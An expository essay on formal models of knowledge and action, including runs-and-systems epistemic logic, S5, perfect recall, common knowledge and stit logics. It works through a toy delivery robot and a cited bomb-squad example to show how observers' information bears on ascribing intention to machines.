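# How what an observer knows changes what a robot can be said to intend: formal models of histories, knowledge and levels of description

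## Histories, observers and descriptions: the concepts and a worked robot

A formal model of an agent describes mathematically how a person or machine could behave and what each observer can tell about that behaviour. Computer scientists use such models to analyse networks of computers that exchange messages, and philosophers use them to study knowledge. The models also help with the question of whether a machine can be said to intend something. For example, when two people watch a delivery robot leave its dock and turn left, one may say that it intends to reach room A, while the other says that it only follows its program.

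Nobody can judge either claim until they know what else the robot could have done, whether it would sometimes turn left on the way to somewhere other than room A, and what each of the two people could see. The two people may also be describing different things, since one may be thinking of a machine that moves between rooms and the other of a processor that reads values from memory. Judging the claims also requires a definition of "intends" that applies to a robot.

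### The robot and its four histories

The robot is a made-up example, small enough to work through by hand. It stores a destination, A or B, and its battery level on leaving the dock, high or low. These two values determine everything it does. At time 0 it stands at the dock, and at time 1 it turns. With a high battery, it turns left for A or right for B and arrives at time 2. With a low battery, it turns left whatever its destination, because the charger is on that side, then charges at time 2 and arrives at time 3.

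A *state* is everything the model records about the system at one moment, here the two stored values and the robot's place. A *history* is one complete way events could unfold, with a state for every time. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook on the subject, calls a history a "run" and defines it as a function from times to states of the whole system. It defines a system as a nonempty set of runs. Modelling the robot therefore means listing its four histories.

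| History | Destination | Battery | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | A | high | turns left | at A | still at A | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| h2 | A | low | turns left | charging | at A | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| h3 | B | high | turns right | at B | still at B | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| h4 | B | low | turns left | charging | at B | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |

Each destination has probability 1/2 and a low battery has probability 1/4. Destination and battery level are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and a low battery alone gives no information about where the robot is going. The entries "still at A" and "still at B" follow the textbook's convention that a system that has stopped stays in the same state.

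The robot turns left in three of the four histories, but in one of those, h4, it is going to B. The person who says that it intends to reach room A could therefore be wrong about the destination, even if machines can have intentions.

### What an observer knows

An *observer* is anyone or anything whose information the model represents. Three people watch the robot:

- A bystander sees only places, and this includes which side of the hall the robot is on after its turn.
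- A technician sees the places and also a light that shows the battery level.
- A designer reads both stored variables.

The robot can count as an observer too, because its stored values are information that the model represents.

An observer's *local state* is the model's representation of the information the observer has at a given time. The observer's *information cell* at that time is the set of histories that the local state does not rule out. At time 0 the bystander sees a robot at the dock, which fits all four histories, so the bystander's cell is {h1, h2, h3, h4}. If the battery is low, the technician's cell at time 0 is {h2, h4}. The designer's cell never contains more than one history.

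*Knowledge* is truth throughout the cell. The technician who sees a low battery knows at time 0 that the robot will turn left, because it turns left in both h2 and h4. She does not know that it will end up at A, because in h4 it ends up at B. Written out, with K for "the observer knows that" and φ for any statement:

Kφ is true at (h, t) exactly when φ is true at every (h′, t′) where the observer has the same local state as at (h, t).

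In the general theory, t′ may differ from t because Fagin and colleagues measure time on a clock outside the system, and an agent may not know the time on that clock. The robot's observers all know the time, so they only need to compare histories at the same moment, and a cell can be just a set of histories.

Saying that an observer "cannot distinguish" two histories means only that the observer's information is insufficient to show which one is occurring, as Fagin and colleagues remark about their own use of the word. The technician understands that a trip to A and a trip to B are different, even when she cannot tell which one she is watching.

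The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a very similar example. Zoe wants to know whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. These two yes-or-no facts make four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard but has good hearing, and the hen always clucks while the dog never barks, so she can distinguish the two worlds with a hen from the two without one, but cannot distinguish the worlds within each pair. If there is a hen and no dog, Zoe knows that there is a hen, does not know whether there is a dog, and knows that she does not know. The technician is in Zoe's position, where the battery light corresponds to the clucking and the destination corresponds to the silent dog.

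Under this definition, the actual history is always in the observer's cell, so no observer knows anything false. Representing a mistaken belief requires a different relation between histories. Observers also know every logical consequence of what they know, which no person does.

Fagin and colleagues describe this kind of knowledge as external: someone who reasons about the system ascribes it to the agents, and the agents need not compute it or be able to answer questions with it. They are willing to ascribe it even to wires. The earlier paper *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) contrasts this approach with the classical one in AI, which determines what a machine knows from the formulas and data structures in its memory. On the external approach, a component knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole system in which the component's own local state is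 the same. Saying that the robot "knows" its destination therefore means that its local state fixes the destination, and implies nothing about understanding. A reader who finds "knows" too generous can substitute "carries the information that" without changing any calculation.

In the lecture notes *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, Sergot (2008) reports a common criticism of logical models of computers, that their possible worlds do not clearly correspond to the states of a real machine. Building cells out of local states provides that correspondence. Anyone who can inspect the robot's memory and observe from the technician's position can check which histories belong in her cell.

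The modeller still has to decide what goes into a local state. Fagin and colleagues describe a sender that must pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that sometimes loses messages. The sender repeats the bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement. In their model, the sender's local state contains only the bit and whether it has received an acknowledgement, not the number of times it has sent the bit. A different choice could change what the sender knows. They admit that finding a good representation is "far more of an art than a science". This also applies to the robot, whose model leaves out worn wheels and people standing in the way.

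The example also assumes that all three observers know the table of histories and lack only the information about which row they are in. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) distinguishes three kinds of agent when someone performs a sensing action. A full observer learns the result, a partial observer learns only that somebody has sensed something, and an oblivious agent does not notice that anything happened. Alice, for example, is a partial observer if she watches Bob peek into a box with a coin in it, because she learns only that Bob now knows which way up the coin lies. The bystander is closest to a partial observer, because he knows that the robot has a battery level and that the level affects the turn, but he cannot see what it is. A passer-by who had never heard of the charger would know less than the bystander and might take every left turn for a trip to A.

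### Fine and coarse descriptions

A *fine description* and a *coarse description* model the same system, but the coarse one merges states that are separate in the fine one. The fine description of the robot includes its place and both stored values. The most natural coarse description includes only its place, so the four possible starting states (A and high, A and low, B and high, B and low, all at the dock) become one state, "at the dock".

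The merger changes what the robot appears able to do. The coarse description allows a left or a right turn from "at the dock", although only one turn can follow from each of the four fine states. Fagin and colleagues argued in the 1986 paper that whether a system is deterministic, meaning that each state has only one possible successor, can depend on how finely one analyses it. A system that looks deterministic may no longer look so at the level of electrons. Conversely, a system whose components are all deterministic can look nondeterministic because the analyst has decided to ignore a message buffer or a single logic gate. The delivery robot is an example of this second case, because the coarse description ignores its two stored values. Anyone who counts an agent's options over a set of histories, as stit ("sees to it that") logics do, should therefore say which description the histories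 come from.

Roboticists use coarse descriptions for good reasons. In *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) the coarse model of a robot's surroundings records which places are next to each other, where the robot and other things are, whether an object is in the robot's hand and whether a place is locked. Rules then say, for instance, that the robot cannot pick up an object unless both are in the same location. For planning an errand from the library to the office that may be all anyone needs. (The word "history" has another sense in that paper. It covers stored statements such as that a book is usually in the library and, failing that, normally in the office.)

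### The intentional stance

The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One works out what the system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given those beliefs and desires. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer. Someone who knows the program can predict the next move by following its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. Someone who traces the currents through the circuits takes the physical stance. An opponent can usually do neither, so they work out the computer's best move instead. Dennett regards the choice among the stances as pragmatic, and on his account, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how someone tries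 to predict or explain its behaviour. His later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends the term to any system that people can predict in this way, "whatever its innards".

In these terms, the person who says the robot follows its program takes the design stance, and the person who says it intends to reach room A takes something like the intentional stance. According to Dennett, one can switch between the two stances without inconsistency. The two people contradict each other solely because one of them uses the word "only", which rules out the other's description.

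But Dennett's stance does not show that the robot intends anything. He capitalized "Intentional" to distinguish his broad notion, which covers beliefs, desires, hopes and other such states, from the narrower question of what someone intends to do. The stance may also make failed predictions too easy to explain away. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first adjust the information or goals they had ascribed, and question the person's rationality last. A bystander who expected the robot at A and finds it at the charger can do the same by adding a desire for a full battery. If he can always add another desire, little could count against his claim about room A. The claim that a system has a given belief, goal or intention is called an *ascription*, a term the computer scientist John McCarthy made familiar for machines. Observers who make an ascription should therefore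 give their evidence for it.

### Two readings of a partition

A partition divides a collection into non-overlapping groups that together cover everything. Information cells form a partition, and so do the merged states of a coarse description. The two partitions are sometimes identical. For example, at time 0 the technician's cells are {h1, h3} if the light shows a high battery and {h2, h4} if it shows a low one. A coarse description that keeps the place and the battery level but drops the destination merges the same pairs at time 0.

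On one reading, each group contains the histories that an observer cannot tell apart. The model still includes the robot's destination. "The robot is bound for A" is true in h1 and false in h3, but the technician does not know which of the two histories she is in. She could find out by looking at the robot's memory, and the designer already knows at the same moment in the same model.

On the other reading, the groups reflect *what a description leaves out*. No state in the coarse description has a destination, so the sentence "the robot is bound for A" is neither true nor false of any starting state, however long anyone watches the robot. Even a designer who knows the destination may prefer this description for working out how often the charger will be in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar limit in standard epistemic logic, which fixes its list of basic propositions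 at the outset and assumes that the list is exhaustive for the agent. The logic can represent an agent who doesn't know whether a listed proposition is true, but not one who has never thought of a proposition.

The two readings are easy to confuse because they share the same mathematics. Even when the robot's stored values allow only one turn, a bystander who cannot tell which way it will turn may conclude that it could turn either way. Similarly, an engineer with a map of places may conclude that the destination is still open, even though it has been in the robot's memory since before the robot left the dock.

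## Computing which histories each observer considers possible

Anyone who has the table of histories, and knows what an observer can see and remember, can work out that observer's information cells mechanically. The method comes from the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, who call it the runs-and-systems approach. It has five steps:

1. List the global states and the histories that pass through them.
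2. Give each observer an observation function, which assigns to every state what the observer sees of it.
3. Decide what each observer remembers and whether they have a clock. Together with the observation function, this fixes the observer's local state at every moment.
4. At each time, put histories in the same cell if the observer has the same local state in them.
5. State which basic facts hold in which states, then check whether a given statement holds throughout the cell.

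A *global state* combines the local states of all the observers with the state of the environment, which covers everything else that matters. At time 1 in h2, for example, the state of the environment is that the robot is on the left side of the hall. The robot's own local state is (A, low), the bystander's is "left", the technician's is "left, low" and the designer's is "left, A, low". An *interpreted system* is a set of histories together with an assignment of basic facts to states. Fagin and colleagues point out that people who analyse the system add this assignment for their own convenience, and that it is not part of the system.

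Not every combination of local states can occur. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) uses the same method for a person working with an automated machine, and notes that data shared between the two can rule out some combinations. At time 0 the robot's memory has four possible settings and the technician's light has two, but only four of the eight combinations occur, because the light copies the battery value. The technician can learn the battery value from the light because the other four combinations are impossible. If a loose wire made all eight possible, she would learn nothing from the light.

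### The robot's information cells

As before, the bystander sees only the robot's place, the technician also sees the battery light, and the designer reads both stored values. The light shows what the battery level was when the robot left the dock, so charging does not change it. All three have a clock. The table includes two bystanders, one who remembers everything he has seen and one who has only what he sees now. It omits the designer, whose cell always contains exactly one history.

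| Time | Robot's place | Bystander, present only | Bystander with memory | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | {h1, h2, h3, h4} | {h1, h2, h3, h4} | high: {h1, h3}; low: {h2, h4} |
| 1 | left side | {h1, h2, h4} | {h1, h2, h4} | high: {h1}; low: {h2, h4} |
| 1 | right side | {h3} | {h3} | {h3} |
| 2 | room A | {h1} | {h1} | {h1} |
| 2 | charger | {h2, h4} | {h2, h4} | {h2, h4} |
| 2 | room B | {h3} | {h3} | {h3} |
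| 3 | room A | {h1, h2} | {h1} or {h2} | high: {h1}; low: {h2} |
| 3 | room B | {h3, h4} | {h3} or {h4} | high: {h3}; low: {h4} |

When the robot turns left, the bystander can rule out only h3. The technician learns more from the turn if the battery is high, because a charged robot turns left only when going to room A. At time 3 in room A, the bystander with memory knows whether the robot has charged, since he either saw it at the charger or did not. The bystander without memory sees only that the robot is in room A, which fits both h1 and h2. The technician doesn't need memory to tell them apart, because she can still read the light.

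The two bystanders watch the same robot from the same spot, but only one of them knows whether the robot charged. People who argue about what an observer knows often leave the observation function and the memory unstated, so they may be arguing about different observers. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the local state include the local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. For a finite-state machine, that is often just the machine's current state. By this rule, if the bystander might report a broken charger after seeing the robot skip it, his memory of the trip belongs in his local state.

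### The truth condition and the principles of S5

Write ℓᵢ(h, t) for observer i's local state in history h at time t. For an observer with a clock, the cell is

Cᵢ(h, t) = {h′ : ℓᵢ(h′, t) = ℓᵢ(h, t)}

and the earlier definition of knowledge becomes: Kᵢφ is true at (h, t) exactly when φ is true at (h′, t) for every h′ in Cᵢ(h, t).

"Has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation. Every history has the same local state as itself, the order of the two histories makes no difference, and if h matches h′ and h′ matches h″, then h matches h″. The principles of the logic known as S5 follow:

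| Principle | Formula | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Kφ → φ | The actual history is in its own cell. |
| Distribution | Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → Kψ | If φ and φ → ψ hold throughout a cell, so does ψ. |
| Generalization | From φ, infer Kφ | What holds everywhere in the system holds in every cell. |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | All histories in a cell have that same cell. |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | All histories in a cell have that same cell. |

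For example, after a left turn, the bystander does not know that the battery is low. His cell is {h1, h2, h4} in each of those three histories, so he lacks this knowledge in all of them and therefore knows that he lacks it.

Philosophers dispute both introspection principles as accounts of human knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jaakko Hintikka rejected negative introspection. On his view, a situation in which I have learned more is an alternative to my present one, but my present one is not an alternative to it, so the relation is not symmetric. Timothy Williamson objects to positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Suppose the bystander judges by eye how far the robot is from the wall. If 2.0 metres looks the same to him as 2.1, and 2.1 the same as 2.2, but 2.0 and 2.2 look different, then "looks the same" is not transitive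 and the distances do not fall into separate cells. The robot example avoids this problem only because its observation functions return exact values. In their 1986 paper, Fagin and colleagues accept that the principles may be controversial for people, but not for the external notion of knowledge that they ascribe to machines.

The distribution and generalization principles together make every observer *logically omniscient*, meaning that they know everything that follows from what they know. Davis and Morgenstern, in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, observe that if real knowledge worked this way, anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical field would know all its theorems. Even in propositional logic, checking whether a conclusion follows is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

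The problem appears even with four histories. A technician who sees a high battery and a left turn has the cell {h1}, so in the model she knows that the robot is bound for A. A real technician would conclude this only if she remembered that a charged robot turns left only when it is going to A, and if she is busy she may never think of it. The cell shows what her information implies, which may be more than she has worked out. Hintikka later proposed adding "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has not yet noticed. Similarly, a modeller could keep a history where a charged robot turns left to go to B in the technician's cell until she realises that the robot's rules exclude it.

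### Clocks and memory

In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi call a system *synchronous* if an agent can have the same local state at two points only when the time is the same at both, so every agent always knows the time. If the bystander without memory also has no clock, then when he sees the robot in room A at time 2, he cannot tell whether it arrived directly or came by way of the charger, because h2 at time 3 looks the same to him. With a clock he would know that the battery was high, since a robot that stops to charge cannot be in room A by time 2.

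An agent has *perfect recall* if its local state preserves everything it has been through. Halpern and colleagues define this formally by taking the sequence of local states the agent has had so far and dropping immediate repetitions. The agent has perfect recall if this sequence is the same at any two points it cannot distinguish. Suppose a bystander remembers every place the robot has been but has no clock. His final record is dock, left, room A in h1 and dock, left, charger, room A in h2. In h1, he can therefore tell that the robot did not charge, but he cannot tell whether it has just arrived in room A or has been there for a while.

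Memory requires more local states. Up to time 3, a bystander with neither clock nor memory has six: dock, left, right, charger, A and B. A bystander with both has ten, because he can have one record at time 0, two at time 1, three at time 2 and four at time 3. In general, as Fagin and colleagues noted in 1986, an agent that never forgets needs unbounded memory, so a finite-state machine is the standard example of an agent that forgets. Such a machine can still remember everything over a limited interaction, such as one delivery, if it has room to store the history.

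These assumptions correspond to axioms that combine knowledge with time. Let ○φ mean that φ holds at the next moment, and □φ that φ holds now and at every later moment. For observers with perfect recall and a clock,

K○φ → ○Kφ.

The proof uses a remark by Halpern and colleagues that if such an observer cannot distinguish two histories at one moment, they could not distinguish them a moment earlier either. Suppose the observer knows now that φ will hold next. Any history still in their cell at the next moment is also in it now, so φ will hold next in that history. The observer will therefore know φ at the next moment.

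Without perfect recall, an observer can know that something will be true later and then not know it when that time comes. This happens to the bystander who sees only the present. At time 2 in h1, he sees the robot in room A and knows that its battery was high when it left the dock. He also knows that this will still be true at time 3. But at time 3 his cell is {h1, h2}, so he no longer knows that the battery was high.

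Perfect recall without a clock supports a related principle, which appears in *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic* (2015):

K□φ → □Kφ.

An observer who knows that something will always hold will always know it. Neither axiom implies that all knowledge lasts. At time 2 in h2, every observer knows that the robot is at the charger. At time 3 the robot is no longer there, so no observer can know that it is.

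Halpern and colleagues also define the opposite property, *no learning*, which holds for agents that never come to distinguish histories they could not distinguish before. The designer neither learns nor forgets, because her cell contains one history from the start. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (Renne, Sack and Yap, 2014) does not assume a common clock. Its models allow agents to be mistaken about the time or disagree about it, unless synchrony is added as a condition.

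### When one observer knows more than another

If the technician's cell lies inside the bystander's cell, she knows everything that he knows. The proof takes two lines:

If the bystander knows φ, then φ is true throughout his cell. Her cell is part of his, so φ is also true throughout hers, and she knows φ too.

After a left turn, the technician's cell is {h1} or {h2, h4}. Both lie inside the bystander's cell, {h1, h2, h4}, so she knows everything he knows. Conversely, if she knows everything he knows, her cell must lie inside his, as long as the language can describe each history. This is because he knows that the actual history is in his cell, so she must know it too, and her cell cannot include any history outside his.

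An observer with memory can know more than one with more sensors but no memory. Consider a fourth observer, a dispatcher, who sees the robot's place and has its destination on a screen, but cannot see the battery light. At every moment, the dispatcher sees everything the bystander sees and also the destination. Suppose that the bystander has memory and the dispatcher does not. When the robot stands in room A at time 3, the dispatcher's cell is {h1, h2}, while the bystander's is {h1} or {h2}, so only the bystander knows whether the robot charged. One must therefore compare the observers' cells at each time, and not just their sensors.

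### Groups, and knowledge about knowledge

The technician and the dispatcher have incomparable information. In h2, after the left turn, the technician's cell is {h2, h4} and the dispatcher's is {h1, h2}. The technician knows that the robot will go to the charger next but not where it is bound, while the dispatcher knows that it is bound for A but not whether it will charge. If they pool what they know, only h2 remains, since {h2, h4} ∩ {h1, h2} = {h2}.

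A group's *distributed knowledge* is what it would know after pooling its members' information. Fagin and colleagues describe it as what a wise man would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. If one observer's cell lies inside another's, the first observer learns nothing from pooling, as when the technician consults the bystander after a left turn.

An observer may not know what another observer knows. In h1, after the left turn, the technician knows that the robot is bound for A because her cell is {h1}, and the dispatcher knows it because his cell is {h1, h2}. But the dispatcher does not know that the technician knows. As far as he can tell, the history may be h2, in which her cell would include h4, a trip to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a model with exactly this structure, in which two agents know a fact and one is unaware that the other knows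 it. The model needs three worlds, two of which agree on the fact but differ in what an agent knows about it, as h1 and h2 do here.

A group has *common knowledge* of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis studied the idea in his account of conventions. For example, drivers who know that red means stop will feel safe at a green light only if they also know that the other drivers know it.

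Halpern and colleagues use a test for common knowledge that is equivalent to checking infinitely many levels of knowledge. The test starts at the actual history, moves repeatedly to any history in some member's cell, and checks whether the fact holds in every history that can be reached. From h1, the dispatcher's cell leads to h2, and from h2, the technician's cell leads to h4. "The robot is bound for A" is false in h4, so it is not common knowledge between them. "The robot turned left" is common knowledge, because no sequence of moves leads to h3. If the technician then says aloud to the dispatcher that the battery is high, both can exclude h2 and h4, and the destination becomes common knowledge.

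Sending a message over a line that may fail is a poor substitute for speaking aloud. In the bit-transmission example, once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver never knows that the acknowledgement arrived, and if the sender acknowledges it in turn, the sender cannot know whether that second acknowledgement arrived. Halpern and Moses (2000), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe communication as a change in a system's state of knowledge. Davis and Morgenstern retell an earlier theorem by Halpern and Moses about two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who must agree through messengers who might not get through. No protocol arranged in advance can guarantee that both will attack, even if every messenger gets through. In the proof, if the last message affects what the receiving general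 does, the sending general cannot be sure what the other will do, because he cannot tell whether the message arrived.

Two people also cannot discover a fact about the world by talking if they had no information about it between them. Fagin and colleagues used this limit in 1986 to show that certain systems rule out states of knowledge that S5 permits. Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob has not found that out. If p were false, Bob could tell her that he does not know p, and she would conclude that p is false. They would then have discovered a fact by talking that they had no information about between them, which is impossible, so p must be true. The same reasoning applies in every state that Alice considers possible, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

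The argument depends on the assumptions that neither Alice nor Bob forgets anything, that they first observe the world independently, and that p has no effect on what happens afterwards. The last of these fails if p is "the line between us is up", and Alice can then reach the state the argument rules out by sending Bob a greeting. If he receives it, he knows that the line is up, but she cannot tell whether he received it. The robot's destination also affects what happens afterwards. In h2 the bystander and the technician could not have worked out the destination at time 0 even by pooling their information, but by time 3 both know it because they have watched where the robot went.

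A reader can check all of this by hand for a short table of histories. Proving that a statement about knowledge and time holds in *every* system is much harder, and how hard depends on the assumptions. With two or more agents and no assumptions about what they remember, Halpern and colleagues list the problem as solvable using computer memory polynomial in the length of the statement. With perfect recall, the known time bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of alternations in phrases like "she knows that he knows that she knows". If the language also includes common knowledge, no computable list of axioms can capture all the valid statements.

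### Situated automata

Stanley Rosenschein, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied this way of thinking to robots. His *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985) criticised the classical approach, which looks for knowledge in a machine's stored sentences, as too limited. His *situated-automata* approach analyses how a machine's state relates to its environment's state over time. In this approach, a machine knows whatever its state is reliably correlated with. The machine need not use logic itself, although the person analysing it does.

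Suppose the delivery robot's wheels have a controller that stores a single bit, left or right. When the bit is "right", the controller's cell is {h3}, so it knows that the robot is going to B with a high battery, even though it contains no sentence about rooms or batteries. When the bit is "left", its cell is {h1, h2, h4}, and it does not know the destination. The robot's memory as a whole determines the destination, so whether "the robot" knows where it is going depends on which part of the robot we take as the observer.

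Engineers can also work in the other direction, from knowledge to hardware. Davis and Morgenstern describe a program by Rosenschein and his colleague Leslie Kaelbling that takes a description of what a robot learns from its sensors and how it should respond, and produces a diagram of a circuit that behaves accordingly. The designer needs to think about what the robot knows, but the circuit does not have to store that description.

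Whether a correlation counts as reliable depends on which histories the modeller lists. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that we can't tell whether a process knows something at one point in a run unless we are given the other possible runs. The charger is on the left in all four of the robot's histories, so by the generalization principle both the robot and the one-bit controller know that it is on the left. But nothing in either of them responds to where the charger is. The modeller knew the charger's position and put only histories that matched it in the table.

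Adding histories to the table can test for this. For example, we could add a history in which someone moves the charger to the right side of the hall overnight and a robot with a low battery still turns left. The robot's local state (A, low) then fits one history with the charger on the left and another with it on the right, so the robot no longer knows where the charger is. Adding histories can enlarge a cell but never shrink it, so the robot can lose knowledge about the charger that it had only because the table was short. The robot can also know more than the modeller. A modeller who has only the table does not know which history is under way, whereas the robot's stored values determine it.

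### Declaring who observes an action

Working out cells by hand is impractical with many actions and observers. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, the modeller instead declares whether each agent is a full, partial or oblivious observer of an action, and a general rule computes the new state of information. Suppose the technician reads the battery light at time 0 while the bystander watches her and a passer-by looks at his phone. She learns the battery level and the bystander learns only that she knows it, but the passer-by still thinks nobody has checked.

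The passer-by's belief is false, so by the truth principle it is not knowledge. The language therefore represents beliefs instead. It also lets actions change who will observe later actions. In its main example, an agent wants to look at a coin in a locked box and let a second agent know that she has looked, without a third finding out. She distracts the third agent, signals to the second, opens the box and looks in. The third agent still believes that nobody knows which side of the coin faces up.

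The language does not cover how people revise such a belief when corrected. If the technician later told the passer-by that she had read the light, the modeller would need a different formalism to represent the passer-by's change of mind.

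## Adding action: what the robot does, can do and knows how to do

Information cells show what each observer can tell about the robot's trip, but not who determined its course. Stit logics add this by treating an action as a restriction on the histories that can still happen. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021) give the example of Ann, who empties her glass of milk and so rules out every history in which the glass stays full.

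### Moments and choice cells

A *moment* is a point in time together with everything that has happened up to then. It has only one past, but several histories may pass through it and then separate, never to rejoin. A robot that is in room A at time 3 after charging is therefore at a different moment from one that went there directly, even though the bystander without memory cannot tell the two apart.

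An agent has a choice only at a moment when more than one history is open. In the coarse description, which records only places, several histories are open at the dock, whereas in the fine description only one is open from the start. A *choice cell* is the set of histories that remain open once an agent has taken one of its available actions. At the dock, the robot's choice cells are {h1, h2, h4} for turning left and {h3} for turning right. On the left side, they are {h1} for going straight to room A and {h2, h4} for going to the charger. At the charger, they are {h2} and {h4}.

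Each history through a moment belongs to exactly one of an agent's choice cells at that moment. An agent cannot choose between two histories before they separate. Histories h2 and h4 both go left and then to the charger, so the robot cannot choose between them at the dock.

When several agents act at once, their choices must be independent, meaning that every combination of choices has at least one history in common. Suppose that, before the robot leaves, the dispatcher enters A or B as the destination while the technician either fits a charged battery or leaves a nearly empty one in. The dispatcher's cells are {h1, h2} for A and {h3, h4} for B. The technician's are {h1, h3} for a charged battery and {h2, h4} for a low one. Every combination has exactly one history in common, so the two choices are independent.

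The robot's turn cannot be a third independent choice in this model. No history has the dispatcher entering A, the technician fitting a charged battery and the robot turning right, because {h1, h2} ∩ {h1, h3} ∩ {h3} is empty. A modeller who wants all three to have a choice must add histories in which the robot acts against its settings.

### Seeing to it that something happens

Write □φ for "φ is true on every history through the present moment" and ◇φ for "φ is true on at least one of them". (In the logic of knowledge and time, □ meant "now and at every later moment", but stit logicians use it differently.) The *Chellas operator*, named after the logician Brian Chellas, has this truth condition:

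[i stit]φ is true at (m, h) exactly when φ is true at (m, h′) for every h′ in the choice cell of agent i at m that contains h.

The *deliberative operator* adds that the result could have failed:

[i dstit]φ = [i stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ.

The two operators give these verdicts on the robot at the dock:

| Result | Histories where it holds | If the robot turns left | If the robot turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
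| On the left side at time 1 | h1, h2, h4 | Chellas and deliberative | neither |
| In room B at time 3 | h3, h4 | neither | Chellas and deliberative |
| In room A at time 3 | h1, h2 | neither | neither |
| In one of the two rooms at time 3 | all four | Chellas only | Chellas only |

Anything unavoidable passes the Chellas test, so the robot sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4 whichever way it turns. The deliberative operator excludes such cases. Despite its name, it does not require the agent to deliberate or to intend the result, and intention needs separate operators.

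In h1 the robot turns left and reaches room A, but it does not see to it that it ends up there, because the same choice cell contains h4, in which it does not reach A. The same test applies to groups, where the group's choice cell is the intersection of its members' cells. Neither the dispatcher nor the technician can alone see to it that the robot turns right. If the dispatcher enters B and the technician fits a charged battery, they see to it together, because h3 is the only history in the intersection.

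Stit theorists express ability as ◇[i stit]φ, which means that some available action secures φ. As Duijf and colleagues note, this avoids an objection by the philosopher Anthony Kenny about a poor darts player who hits the bull's-eye by accident. Hitting it was possible, since it happened, but no throw available to him guaranteed it. Likewise, the robot at the dock has no single turn that guarantees room A. It can still get there by choosing left and then straight on, and some versions of stit have operators for such strategies.

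*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) treats ability as a single monotonic operator, meaning that an agent who can secure a result can also secure anything that follows from it. But being able to secure each of two results does not imply being able to secure them together. The robot can secure a left turn and can secure a right turn, but it cannot secure both at once. Nor does being able to secure "this or that" imply being able to secure one of them. At the dock, the robot can turn left to secure that it will be either in room A or at the charger at time 2, but it cannot secure that it will be in room A, or that it will be at the charger.

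### Four kinds of knowledge about an action

A modeller combines action with knowledge by adding an indistinguishability relation for each agent. In *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019), this relation holds between moment-history pairs. Each pair determines the action the agent is taking, so an agent can know what it is doing as well as where it is.

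The main example is a bomb squad. Ethan tries to switch on the fail-safes of two bombs, L and B. Then Luther must cut a wire on bomb L while Benji cuts one on bomb B. The safe wire to cut is red if that bomb's fail-safe is on and green if it is off, but if neither fail-safe is on, both bombs explode anyway. Ethan manages to switch on only bomb B's fail-safe, and the squad has lost all communication. Luther and Benji both cut red, so bomb L explodes. In one version, Luther does not know what Ethan did. In the other, he has found out, and he cuts red because he secretly works for the terrorists.

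The table lists the four kinds of knowledge. In it, ○ means "at the next moment", Y means "at the previous moment" and "all" means the whole group of agents.

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Example | Uninformed Luther | Informed Luther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing (*ex ante*) | □K□○φ | Bomb B's fail-safe is on | no | yes |
| While choosing (*ex interim*) | K[i stit]○φ | Bomb L will explode | no | yes |
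| After all have chosen (*ex post*) | ○KY[all stit]○φ | The squad's choices set off a bomb | yes | yes |
| Know-how | □K◇K[i stit]○φ | Setting off bomb L | no | yes |

Before choosing, an agent knows a result if it knows that the result will hold whichever action it takes. While choosing, it knows what it is knowingly bringing about. After choosing, it also knows what the others did. An agent knows how to bring about a result if it knows in advance that some available action would let it do so knowingly.

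Uninformed Luther sees to it that bomb L explodes, but not knowingly. Even afterwards he cannot tell which bomb exploded, because the blast is too large. If he had cut the green wire while Benji cut the red one, both bombs would have been safe, and both men would have realised afterwards that Ethan had switched on bomb B's fail-safe. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that uninformed Luther has an excuse and informed Luther is responsible.

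They also point out that uninformed Luther does not know how to make both bombs safe. But informed Luther could not be sure of making both safe on his own either, because Benji might still cut the wrong wire. Setting off bomb L shows the difference in know-how more clearly, because Luther can do it alone in both versions and only his information differs.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that an agent still knows while choosing whatever it knew before choosing, and still knows afterwards whatever it knew while choosing. The first step follows because a result that holds on every history through the moment also holds on every history in the agent's choice cell. For the second, the group's choice cell lies inside each member's cell, so the group also secures whatever the agent knowingly secures. The agent still knows this at the next moment because the model requires agents not to forget,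 a condition like perfect recall with a clock.

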